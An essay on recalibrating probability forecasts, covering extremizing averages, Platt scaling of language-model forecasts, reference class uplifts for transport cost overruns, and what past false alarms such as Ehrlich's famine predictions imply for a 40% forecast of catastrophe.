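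The calculation is simple in terms of odds. Before any flip, the odds that the coin has two heads are 1 to 1. One head doubles the odds and another doubles them again. When forecasters hold entirely separate evidence, their movements away from the starting probability add up on the log-odds scale:

combined log-odds = anchor log-odds + d × (average log-odds − anchor log-odds)

Here the anchor is the probability everyone started from, and d ranges from 1, if the forecasters all have the same evidence, to the number of forecasters, if each has entirely separate evidence. Real groups fall in between. Suppose ten forecasters start from 50% and each arrives at 60%. If they all read the same report, the combined forecast should be 60%, but if each had entirely separate evidence, it should be 98%. Moving an average away from its anchor in this way is called extremizing.

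Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a general version of the result. If forecasters are individually calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of their forecasts will be too close to the base rate. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about the case always gives the base rate, and the more she knows, the more her forecasts vary around it. A forecast that used everyone's knowledge would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed forecaster's. But an average can't vary more than the most variable forecast in it, and it normally varies less. Medians also tend to stay too close to the base rate.

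*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) summarises two psychological reasons for extremizing that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right forecast is 98%, nobody can be more than two points too high, but people can easily be 20 points too low, so the mean falls below 98%. The second is that people hold back when they feel they are missing information. Each person's caution may suit what she knows, but the group is missing less than any one of its members, so the average is more cautious than the group's evidence warrants. Baron and colleagues found that groups of experts needed less extremizing than groups of non-experts, which fits the second reason because experts should feel they are missing less. They also found that medians needed less than means, which fits the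 first because lopsided errors distort a median less.

People often extremize by pushing an average forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. Satopää and Ungar point out that this is reliable only when the base rate is 50%. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidently found reasons to expect more rain than usual, so combining their evidence should raise the forecast, but pushing it towards 0% would lower it. Researchers have extremized real forecasts by multiplying their distance from an anchor, measured in log-odds, by 1.73. Here, that would raise the forecast to 39% if the anchor is the 20% base rate, but lower it to 19% if the anchor is 50%.

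The anchor matters even more for the 40% forecast. If 40% is the average of a group whose members all started from 5%, extremizing by the same amount gives 81%. With an anchor of 50%, it gives 33%. By contrast, shrinking one person's noisy 40% halfway to 5% gave 16%. The 81% is justified only if the group's members found a good deal of separate evidence, which seems unlikely if they all read the same few arguments about an unprecedented event. If they disagree mainly because each made different mistakes in weighing those arguments, averaging has already removed some of the noise, and there is no separate evidence to justify extremizing.

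The proof also assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated. When they are overconfident, this offsets some of the underconfidence that averaging introduces, and the average needs less extremizing. Han and Budescu note that Mellers and colleagues, who worked on the same tournament as Moore, generally found the best b for averages to be above 1 but sometimes below it. Telling which applies to a new group requires checking how its earlier averages turned out.

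### Economists at different horizons

Han and Budescu tested recalibration on a quarterly European Central Bank survey in which economists spread their probability over ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. The data covered 99 experts from 2001 to 2017, with forecasts for the current year and up to six years ahead. Their formula uses a single number, γ, which works like b, to move each forecast toward or away from an anchor that gives every range on the questionnaire equal probability. This anchor is arbitrary. The growth question had 10 ranges in early 2008 and 24 in late 2009, so the anchor fell from 10% to about 4% only because the bank changed its questionnaire.

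They first worked out the best γ for each forecast after the outcome was known. This lowered Brier scores by between 45% and 57% on average, but hindsight can improve almost any forecast. The best γ also varied widely between similar cases. In the first quarter of 2001, two economists forecast inflation for the same year. The best γ was 0.62 for one, whose forecast needed compressing, and 3.91 for the other, whose forecast needed stretching.

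A more useful test is whether a γ chosen from earlier forecasts improves later ones. For each quarter and horizon, Han and Budescu averaged the experts' probabilities, waited for the outcome, found the γ that would have been best for that average, and applied it to the individual experts' next round of forecasts. The table gives the mean Brier scores before and after this correction. (They use a version of the score for several ordered ranges, so the numbers aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.)

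| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction improved scores for the current year by about a third and made 79% of the individual forecasts better. Beyond the current year, it made the forecasts worse in every case except next year's inflation, where it made little difference. One likely reason is that correcting a five-year forecast requires five-year forecasts that are at least five years old, and the economy may have changed since then. The 2008 financial crisis, in the middle of this period, probably also hurt the results.

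Han and Budescu also conclude that longer-term forecasts need more aggressive recalibration, because their average γ was higher. This conclusion is weakly supported, because it relies on the calculation made with hindsight, a minority of very large values raises the average, and the pattern reverses for unemployment five or six years ahead. The results in the table are better evidence, and they do not suggest that anyone could have chosen a helpful γ for long-range forecasts in advance.

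### Language models

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently, and another copy looks into their disagreements. The researchers found that the models' forecasts were too close to 50%. One question was whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The model's reasoning put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but its final answer was 97%, to allow for unknowns.

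Their remedy is Platt scaling, the name for the log-odds formula when it is used to correct a forecasting system. They set a to 0 and b to √3, about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. They took this value of b from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts, to avoid fitting it to their test questions. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for forecasting systems, the correction lowered the Brier score for the average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They attribute the excess caution to the models' training, but some of it may come from averaging, since the ten runs could find different articles.

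Corrections fitted to one set of questions helped much less on another. The Platt correction scored 0.1071 when Alur and colleagues fitted it to ForecastBench itself, leaving out each question in turn. It scored a worse 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different set, so about half the gain disappeared. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, scored 0.1097 when fitted to ForecastBench and 0.1134 when fitted to the other set, which is barely better than no correction. A correction with one or two fitted numbers is therefore a better choice than an elaborate curve for someone with little relevant data.

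Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, scored 0.1110 on the same questions without any correction. Stretching improves their forecasts too, and the best b for them is 1.72, almost the same value the researchers used for their system. Each forecast was the median of about eight superforecasters, so the improvement doesn't show that each of them was too cautious. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should correct both sides. When they did so, their system still scored better, although its lead over the uncorrected superforecasters was not statistically significant.

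An improvement in the average score is very weak evidence that a correction improves small probabilities. With a b of 1.73, a 2% forecast becomes 0.12%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score for that question improves by only 0.0004, so a few hundred questions can hardly show whether the change was wise. Alur and colleagues got their largest gains from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Applying their correction to a 2% risk of catastrophe divides the estimate by about 17, based on results from very different questions.

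Pushing forecasts away from 50% doesn't remove directional bias either, such as the overestimates in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. If a model forecasts 60% when the right figure is 50%, Platt scaling with *a* set to 0 moves the forecast to 67%. Correcting this bias requires a negative *a*, which someone has to estimate from outcomes.

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to be biased. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain request for a probability in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December of that year. In one variation, they told the model to guard against overconfidence and consider the uncertainties carefully. In another, they warned it against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. The table shows how these and some other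 instructions changed the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

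The warnings about overconfidence and anchoring had no measurable effect on accuracy. The overconfidence warning didn't bring forecasts closer to 50% either, and it may have targeted the wrong fault if these models hedge like the ones Alur tested. The instructions to use base rates and frequencies helped a little, but these gains were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that didn't account for repeated questions and models. The Bayesian instruction clearly reduced accuracy in both analyses. It worsened scores by 0.030, which is a large change for models that typically scored between 0.208 and 0.227.

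The Bayesian instruction and Platt scaling both moved forecasts away from 50%, but the instruction made them worse and Platt scaling made them better. This is probably because Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order and on the same side of 50%, whereas a new instruction can change an answer in any direction. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined instructions and added two reasoning models, but no combination produced a statistically significant gain after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. Alur and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt did little to stop hedging. Newer models may respond better to such instructions, but for now there is much better evidence for correcting forecasts afterwards.

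### What carries over to long-range questions

Recalibration requires many resolved forecasts of the same kind, usually more than a single person can supply. The average tournament forecaster answered 65 questions. If she is right about 63% of the time, the standard error of that figure is about six points, so she can't detect two points of overconfidence from her own record. Pooling everyone's forecasts helps less than one would expect from the number of participants, because they all answered questions from the same set of 344, and a few surprising outcomes would have affected most of them. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters is more reliable, since both groups faced the same surprises.

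In the tournament, confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, and the gap between them stayed small throughout. People seem to have known roughly how much less they could foresee from further away, which is somewhat encouraging for longer horizons. But the questions were open for 114 days on average and 549 days at most. The economists' forecasts covered longer periods, and a correction based on their earlier results stopped working beyond the current year.

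To correct a forecast about 2100 by the same method, a forecaster in 2026 would need a large set of forecasts about 2026 from about 1952. She can instead make short-range forecasts in her own field and check how often they come true. If her "certain" forecasts often fail, she has good reason to distrust her near-certainties about 2100 as well. Her short-range b is much less likely to carry over, because the overconfidence of Tetlock's experts varied so much with the horizon and the subject. If the 40% is a group's average, she should ask the members what evidence each used and what probability each started from, because the size and direction of any extremizing depend on their answers.

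## When do similar past cases give a usable correction?

A forecaster without a long record of her own can sometimes use other people's. If many people have made the same kind of forecast, she can look up how far off they usually were and adjust her number accordingly. Governments correct cost estimates for roads and railways this way, and few corrections are based on as much data. Forecasts about 2100 mostly don't meet the conditions this method requires.

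### The planning fallacy

People who plan a project tend to underestimate its cost, duration and risks and to overestimate its benefits, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In one small example, Japanese students finished their essays later than they expected. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the fallacy to the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the project at hand instead of the results of similar past projects.

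*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an experiment in which reminding people of outside information made their predictions more accurate. New college students predicted how well they would do compared with others in their major, and on average they expected to beat 84% of them. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and their peers' scores, which they already knew, and their ratings were 20% lower. They still expected to beat about two-thirds of their peers. Since the average for everyone has to be about half, the reminder removed only around half of the error.

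Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, has compared forecasts with outcomes for several hundred transport projects. After inflation, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Rail lines carried about half the forecast number of passengers. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and models can't explain this, because they would produce errors that average near zero and shrink as methods improve. Cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years his data cover. He blames optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding.

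A few very large overruns can pull the average well above zero even when the typical estimate is right, because a project can't come in more than 100% under budget but can cost two or three times what its planners expected. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) reports a median overrun of zero and a mean of 42% for more than 5,000 IT projects. For roads and rail, the median as well as the mean is well above zero, so the typical estimate was too low. Some researchers still attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to bias. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and consider the question far from settled. A planner can correct for past overruns without knowing what caused them, provided the same causes still apply.

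### Reference class forecasting

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi turned this kind of data into a procedure for the UK Department for Transport. They collected finished projects of each type, including 172 roads, and calculated each project's overrun, the percentage by which its final cost exceeded the estimate when the decision to build was made. Then they plotted the share of projects at or below each level of overrun. Of the roads, 40% overran by 10% or less, and 80% by 32% or less.

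The funder of a new road has to decide what risk of exceeding the budget to accept. If the funder accepts a 20% risk, planners add 32% to the estimate, because that would have been enough for 80% of the earlier roads. They call this addition an uplift. A motorway estimated at £100 million then gets a budget of £132 million. Accepting a 50% risk lowers the uplift to 15% and the budget to £115 million, while accepting only a 10% risk raises the budget to £145 million. Nobody has to foresee what will go wrong with this motorway, because the overruns on earlier roads already include the effects of problems such as soft ground and late contractors.

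A planner may still ask whether her project is riskier or safer than the past ones, but this step can easily reintroduce optimism. When Fox recalled how long other curriculum teams had taken, someone asked him how their own team compared, and he said it was slightly below average. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise mentions reductions for planners who can show they are unusually capable.

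The UK finance ministry's general guidance gives appraisers more discretion. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* sets a range of uplifts for each type of project, and appraisers have to decide where in the range theirs belongs. For standard civil engineering, the range is 3% to 44% of the capital cost and 1% to 20% of the duration. A £100 million scheme with a five-year schedule would therefore get a budget of £103 million to £144 million, and between about three weeks and a year of extra time. For non-standard civil engineering, the budget could be anywhere from £106 million to £166 million. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) tells appraisers to use these percentages only when they lack better data. A planner who is sure that her scheme is well run will find reasons to put it near the bottom of the range, even though the uplift is meant to correct for that confidence.

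The transport uplifts were first used in practice in October 2004, when engineers at Arup reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. The department's rail uplifts were 40% for a 50% risk of overrun and 57% for a 20% risk, which gave budgets of £357 million and £400 million. By that standard, the promoters were more likely than not to overspend. Arup thought even these budgets might be too low, because the uplifts came from projects whose backers were ready to build, and the tram was at an earlier stage. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the review led to a re-evaluation of the scheme.

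### What happened to budgets afterwards

The UK made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that date and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects from the previous two decades. The department sets budgets that have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had used computer simulations of cost risks instead. The planners had aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% of the projects did.

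The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the improvement. The earlier figure covers large public projects in general, whereas 35 of Park's 39 projects were road schemes, which tend to overrun less. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included the uplift. Flyvbjerg's roads cost an average of 20.4% more than estimated. Adding 15% to those estimates would have reduced the average overrun to 1.204 / 1.15 − 1, or 4.7%, which is also how much Park's road schemes overran. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the uplifts made budgets more realistic without making roads cheaper or the underlying estimates better, which a correction can't be expected to do.

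The uplifts may have been slightly too large for most projects. Of the 39 projects, 62% stayed within budget, and the median project finished about 5% below it. But this evidence is weak, because if each project had an even chance of staying within budget, 39 projects would do at least this well about one time in ten. The worst project overran by 176%, which no reasonable uplift would have covered.

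Uplifts may also change how planners behave. Flyvbjerg warned that builders tend to spend reserves because they are there. Park mentions a second danger, that planners who expect an uplift will submit even lower estimates. If they cut their estimates by 13%, a 15% uplift only restores the original figure. Park's figures can't be used to tell how common either reaction was, because a project that needed its whole budget looks the same as one that spent the money because it was available. The figures also leave out cancelled projects, which may have included some of the worst.

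An uplift that is right on average can still lead to bad decisions about particular projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower schemes financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting screened out some dams that would have lost money, but it also greatly increased the number of worthwhile dams that were rejected. Lowering every forecast of catastrophe because most have been too high involves the same trade-off, since it also means dismissing some that were right.

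### What makes the correction sound

A reference class has to be large, especially when the cases vary widely. Oxford Global Projects, whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, recalculated the 2004 uplifts with several times as many projects.

| Type of project | Projects, 2004 | Uplift at 50% risk | Uplift at 20% risk | Projects, 2020 | Uplift at 50% risk | Uplift at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
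| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The typical road overrun hardly changed, but the typical rail overrun roughly halved, even though the original rail class had more than twice the 20 cases that Oxford Global Projects regards as the minimum for a reference class. With the 2020 figure, the Edinburgh tram would have needed £303 million for an even chance of staying within budget, less than the £320 million that had looked too optimistic in 2004. For an 80% chance, it would still have needed about £408 million.

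The past estimates also have to be of the same kind as the new one. The 2020 uplifts apply to a basic cost estimate, so a planner who adds them to a figure that already includes a contingency corrects for the same risk twice. The uplifts also depend on how early the estimate is made. For a rail project, the uplift at 20% risk is 60% at final approval, 77% at the outline stage and 121% at the first strategic stage, while the uplift at 50% risk is 19% at all three. This suggests that early estimates need a much wider margin but no larger shift in the central figure, which would be a useful lesson for long-range forecasting. It is less convincing because the increases from final approval, 17 and 61 percentage points, are identical for rail, roads, bridges and buildings. The consultants apparently did not estimate them separately for each of these types.

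The similarity of the past cases matters as much as how many there are. Cantarelli and colleagues report mostly favourable results for reference class forecasting, but one of the studies they reviewed found that it beat the alternatives only when the reference class closely resembled the project. Another found that it worked for large, similar chemical plants but failed for a mix of small ones. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt the method, because the existing estimates were already good. Applying the British uplifts to those projects would probably have made the forecasts worse.

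Finally, a cost overrun is a ratio of actual to forecast cost, so a small bypass and a billion-pound motorway can go into the same distribution. Each road adds a measured error, and a few hundred roads are enough to show the size of the typical error and how often much larger ones occur.

The 40% forecast of catastrophe meets none of these conditions well. Past predictions of catastrophe are the obvious comparison, but they differ in the danger, the period covered and the forecaster's confidence. Each outcome is only a yes or a no, which is much less informative than an overrun of 32%. A collection of such predictions can still show whether people tend to predict catastrophe too readily, but it can't be used to build an uplift table.

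The planning fallacy also doesn't show whether the forecaster should raise or lower her 40% forecast of catastrophe by 2100. Planners are optimistic about projects they want to see built, and she doesn't want the catastrophe to happen. Her forecast is too low if the general lesson is that people underestimate how much will go wrong, but too high if the lesson is that things take longer than people expect. The second lesson may apply to a company's schedule for its own AI system, but whether it applies to forecasts of the whole field depends on how those forecasts have turned out.

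### Errors over longer periods

If errors grew steadily with the length of a forecast, a forecaster could measure them over a few years and extrapolate. The transport data don't reliably show such a trend. Projects planned to take three years overran their budgets by 13%, five-year projects by 20% and ten-year projects by 30%, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once Oxford Global Projects allowed for differences between types of project. Long projects may overrun more because they are different sorts of project, in which case extending the trend to 75 years would be meaningless. Tetlock's results for political experts also don't separate the effect of time from that of expertise.

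Technological trends are a harder test of using past cases, because a trend can hold for a long time and then stop. For decades, the speed at which processors carried out instructions in sequence rose exponentially, through several changes of hardware. Anyone relying on that record around 2000 would have expected the rise to continue. The trend broke down in 2004, when engineers could no longer cut the energy used per operation as fast as they were increasing speed. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* presents this as a case where understanding the mechanism was a better basis for forecasting than extrapolating the trend.

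A commenter suspected hindsight and asked whether anybody had predicted the breakdown beforehand. A researcher then checked the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps on Muehlhauser's behalf. They included warnings of a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions, accurately placed somewhere in 2003–2005. The researcher found people who had said that the wall might stop progress, but nobody who had said that it would. The 2001 to 2005 editions also included projected processor speeds that turned out to be far too high. The roadmaps describe these speeds as targets, though, so it isn't clear that they should count as failed predictions.

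This makes long-range forecasts hard to use as a reference class even when the outcome is known. Scoring one requires establishing what its author expected, by what date and with what confidence. "There may be a wall in 2005" can't be wrong, and a missed target is weak evidence of what the engineers believed. A road's cost estimate at approval doesn't have this problem.

### Which class?

Muehlhauser describes a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view gives the better forecast when problems have similar causes, people are habitually optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. For events without precedent, he thinks it only leads to arguments about which past cases are similar. He would rather think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the considerations clearly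 favour one side. He complains that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different class of past cases and get a different answer. He also finds the answers too precise. For example, he doesn't believe anyone could know from past cases that the next great acceleration in growth will bring a doubling time of between a month and a year.

Hanson argues that new theories are very easy to invent but that people can test them properly only on familiar matters, so on unfamiliar ones they should rely on categories that have already proved useful. He answers the complaint that everyone picks a different class by saying he never claimed there was one true analogy.

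The evidence from projects supports Yudkowsky's view of when a reference class works, since its success there depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. His alternative, drawing loose qualitative conclusions from reasoning about causes, is less help to a forecaster who has already arrived at 40%. She can't use such conclusions to choose between publishing 40% and 15%, and she now doubts her own reasoning about causes.

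Muehlhauser calls the stalemate "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering with its own reference class. He recommends using several classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific one knows about the case. Someone choosing a restaurant in a new city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her usual preference for Asian food. If she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet, she should override the result. Muehlhauser also wants people to say "an outside view", because "*the* outside view" favours one class and tends to end the conversation. Kokotajlo goes further and proposes dropping the term altogether, which has the advantage of making people name the class or method they used.

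Combining classes still requires judgement, even with good data. Suppose a British authority plans a bridge with an estimated cost of £100 million. In the 2020 data, 117 bridges and tunnels worldwide overran by 28% on average, while the six British ones overran by 60%. Either class is defensible because the first has more cases and the second has more similar ones. They imply average final costs of £128 million and £160 million. Using the midpoint, £144 million, limits the error to £16 million if either class is right, but it gives the six British projects as much weight as all 117.

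The signal-and-noise formula gives a better answer. Overruns on individual bridges and tunnels had a standard deviation of 62 percentage points in Flyvbjerg's data, so the average of the six British projects has a standard error of about 25 points. If real differences between countries are typically about 10 points, the British average should get a weight of 10² / (10² + 25²), or 14%, and the expected cost is about £132 million. The 10 points are an assumption, which the authority could check by comparing other countries. Oxford Global Projects recommends the worldwide class here, partly because its tests found no significant difference between British and foreign bridges. But with six British cases, those tests were very unlikely to detect a difference unless it was enormous.

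The forecaster of catastrophe has no such data for calculating weights. Suppose one colleague proposes a class in which 1% of cases ended in disaster, and another proposes one in which 10% did. Moving her 40% estimate halfway towards each base rate on the log-odds scale gives 8% and 21%. If she first averages the two base rates, she gets 5.5%, and her estimate becomes 16%. If she averages their log-odds instead, she gets a base rate of 3.2% and an estimate of 13%. Averaging either way keeps her from relying entirely on the worse class. But if a third colleague adds a class with a base rate of 50%, the simple average rises to 20% and her estimate to 29%. Anyone who dislikes her answer can change it by proposing another class, so she should choose the classes and their weights before calculating the estimate they produce.

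## What do past false alarms show?

People most often compare a forecast of catastrophe with earlier forecasts of catastrophe, whose record looks terrible. Experts predicted mass starvation, economic collapse from resource shortages and the loss of most animal species, all by dates that have passed, and none of it happened. The argument from this record is that people should discount a new alarm before reading the case for it, and that the forecaster with the 40% estimate should discount her own.

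Eminent people raised some of the failed alarms. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary in a libertarian magazine, lists several. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, predicted that 75–80% of animal species would be extinct by 1995. In 1979 the biologist Norman Myers said the world could lose a quarter of all species by 2000, and another biologist, Thomas Lovejoy, estimated between a seventh and a fifth. These men knew far more about wildlife than most of their readers, who would have struggled to find the mistakes. Because the old alarms convinced people too, finding a new one convincing is weaker evidence that it is right than a reader may think.

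The economist Julian Simon also had an explanation for why such forecasts fail. According to Pooley and Tupy (2020, *Luck or insight?*), he expected people to respond to a scarce and expensive resource by using less of it, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. A forecaster can see a trend towards disaster but can't list inventions that nobody has made yet. If Simon was right, even careful forecasters will tend to overestimate the danger. This would be a directional bias with a known cause, so correcting for it should work on future alarms as well as past ones.

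### Ehrlich's famines

The best-known false alarm is *The Population Bomb*, in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the first edition, as quoted by *Reason*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. In the revised edition, he changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s" and wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, a handful compared with the number who would starve later.

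The world death rate fell instead, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023. Reason adds that the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, while the world's population more than doubled. Famines killed more than ten million people in many past decades, including the 1960s. They now kill about one to two million a decade, according to Our World in Data figures reprinted in HumanProgress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

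Ehrlich later gave Voice of America two defences. One was that the famine had become "dispersed", with ten to fifteen million people a year dying who would have lived on an adequate diet. Counting deaths that way makes his forecast of ten million a year look much less wrong, but it doesn't support his claim that nothing could stop the death rate from rising. The other defence was that measures adopted after warnings like his had reduced the number of large famines. That may be partly true, and it would defend a warning of famine unless governments acted, but Ehrlich had written that crash programmes would come too late to prevent such famines.

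A more sympathetic obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, calls his warnings overstated but at least plausible at the time, and notes that older scientists had issued similar ones. This may be a fair judgement of Ehrlich, but it is a weak defence of alarms in general, because the critics' complaint is that alarms seem plausible when they are made.

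### The wager

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich would choose $1,000 worth of raw materials and a date more than a year away. If their price had risen by then, after inflation, Simon would pay him the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. (Reason says the basket's price had fallen by more than half, and Pooley and Tupy say by 36%. The cheque is 58% of $1,000, but US consumer prices had risen by more than half since 1980, so it is only about 36% of the original stake in 1990 money. The smaller figure is probably the right one.)

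Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, found that Ehrlich would have won most bets of this kind, although many people took the result as proof that resources would not run out. They calculated how the price of equal sums invested in the same five metals would have changed over the decade starting in each year from 1900. The decade Ehrlich actually bet on was among his 15 worst out of 98. Pooley and Tupy replied with data up to 2019, measuring prices by the hours a manual worker needed to earn the money. In a second calculation, they left out years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have been void if the country had been at war in late September 1990.

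| Analysis | Number of bets | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten years, prices after inflation | 98 | 61% | 39% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years, prices after inflation | 83 | 59% | 41% |
| Pooley and Tupy, ten years, prices in hours of work | 110 | 46% | 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy, the same without war years | 73 | 30% | 70% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, for both sides. Ten-year bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years, and the period from 1900 to 2007 contains only ten separate decades. Six wins out of ten could easily happen by chance. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite used separate decades, and found that Simon would have won five of the ten, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Pooley and Tupy's measure is a sensible way to judge how well off workers are, but it favours Simon because wages have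 risen much faster than general prices. It also isn't what the two men agreed to bet on.

The bet was therefore a poor test of their theories. Suppose, using the most favourable figure for each man, that Ehrlich's view of the world implies he should win 61% of such bets and Simon's implies Simon should win 70%. Simon's win was then 1.8 times as likely if Simon was right as if Ehrlich was, so a neutral observer who gave Simon's view a 50% chance beforehand should have raised that to about 64%. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, doubts that the result justifies even this shift, because prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, and all of them could be running down together. Ehrlich's death-rate forecast is much stronger evidence about his judgement than the bet people remember, because he made it with near certainty and it failed outright.

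A collection of failed alarms will include Ehrlich's losing bet with Simon on metal prices but leave out a less remembered bet from the same year. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, recounts that a few months after Simon's win, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser because 1990 was the hottest year on record by three measures. Ellsaesser did not change his mind and thought Hansen had been lucky, as Ehrlich's defenders later said of Simon.

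### What twenty failures are worth

Suppose someone has nevertheless assembled a fair list of twenty alarms, and all twenty failed. The simplest way to turn this into a number is Laplace's rule of succession. After n trials with s successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of twenty alarms came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%. The rule starts from 50% because it assumes that, before the first alarm, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Most people would start much lower for a catastrophe. Someone who initially expected one alarm in twenty to come true, and held that view about as firmly as twenty observations would justify, would end at 1/40, or 2.5%.

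The rule ignores how likely each forecaster thought catastrophe was. If each of the twenty forecasters correctly gave catastrophe a 50% chance, the probability that none of the predicted catastrophes would happen is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If each correctly gave it a 2% chance, the probability is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Twenty failed alarms are therefore overwhelming evidence against confident alarms but hardly any evidence against modest ones.

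A reader might start out thinking that people who raise alarms are equally likely to state the right odds or odds ten times too high. The table shows what she should think after twenty false alarms, depending on how confident the alarms were. The last two columns give her probability that a new alarm of the same kind will prove right.

| Probability each alarm gave | Chance of 20 failures if the odds were right | Chance if the odds were ten times too high | Reader's estimate before the record | Reader's estimate after it |
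|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 15% | 30% | 9% |
| 40% | 1 in 27,000 | 28% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 80% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 67% | 96% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The twenty failures reduce the reader's estimate by nearly three-quarters for a 40% alarm and by about 15% for a 2% alarm. Her estimate in the last row is well below 2% almost entirely because she suspected from the start that the odds were inflated. Someone who dismisses a 2% warning "because these predictions never come true" is mostly relying on a suspicion he already had.

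The 6% figure counts against the 40% forecast only if the twenty earlier alarms resemble that forecast, and they may differ from it in several ways.

Few people who raised alarms before the 1990s gave probabilities, so those whose alarms proved false may not have been claiming a 40% chance. Ehrlich wrote that people "will" starve, which implies a probability of nearly 100%, while Myers said the world "could" lose a quarter of its species, which might mean anything from 5% upwards. If most of the famous failures were stated as certainties, they show that predictions of certain catastrophe deserve little trust, but someone would still need to examine the 40% forecasts separately.

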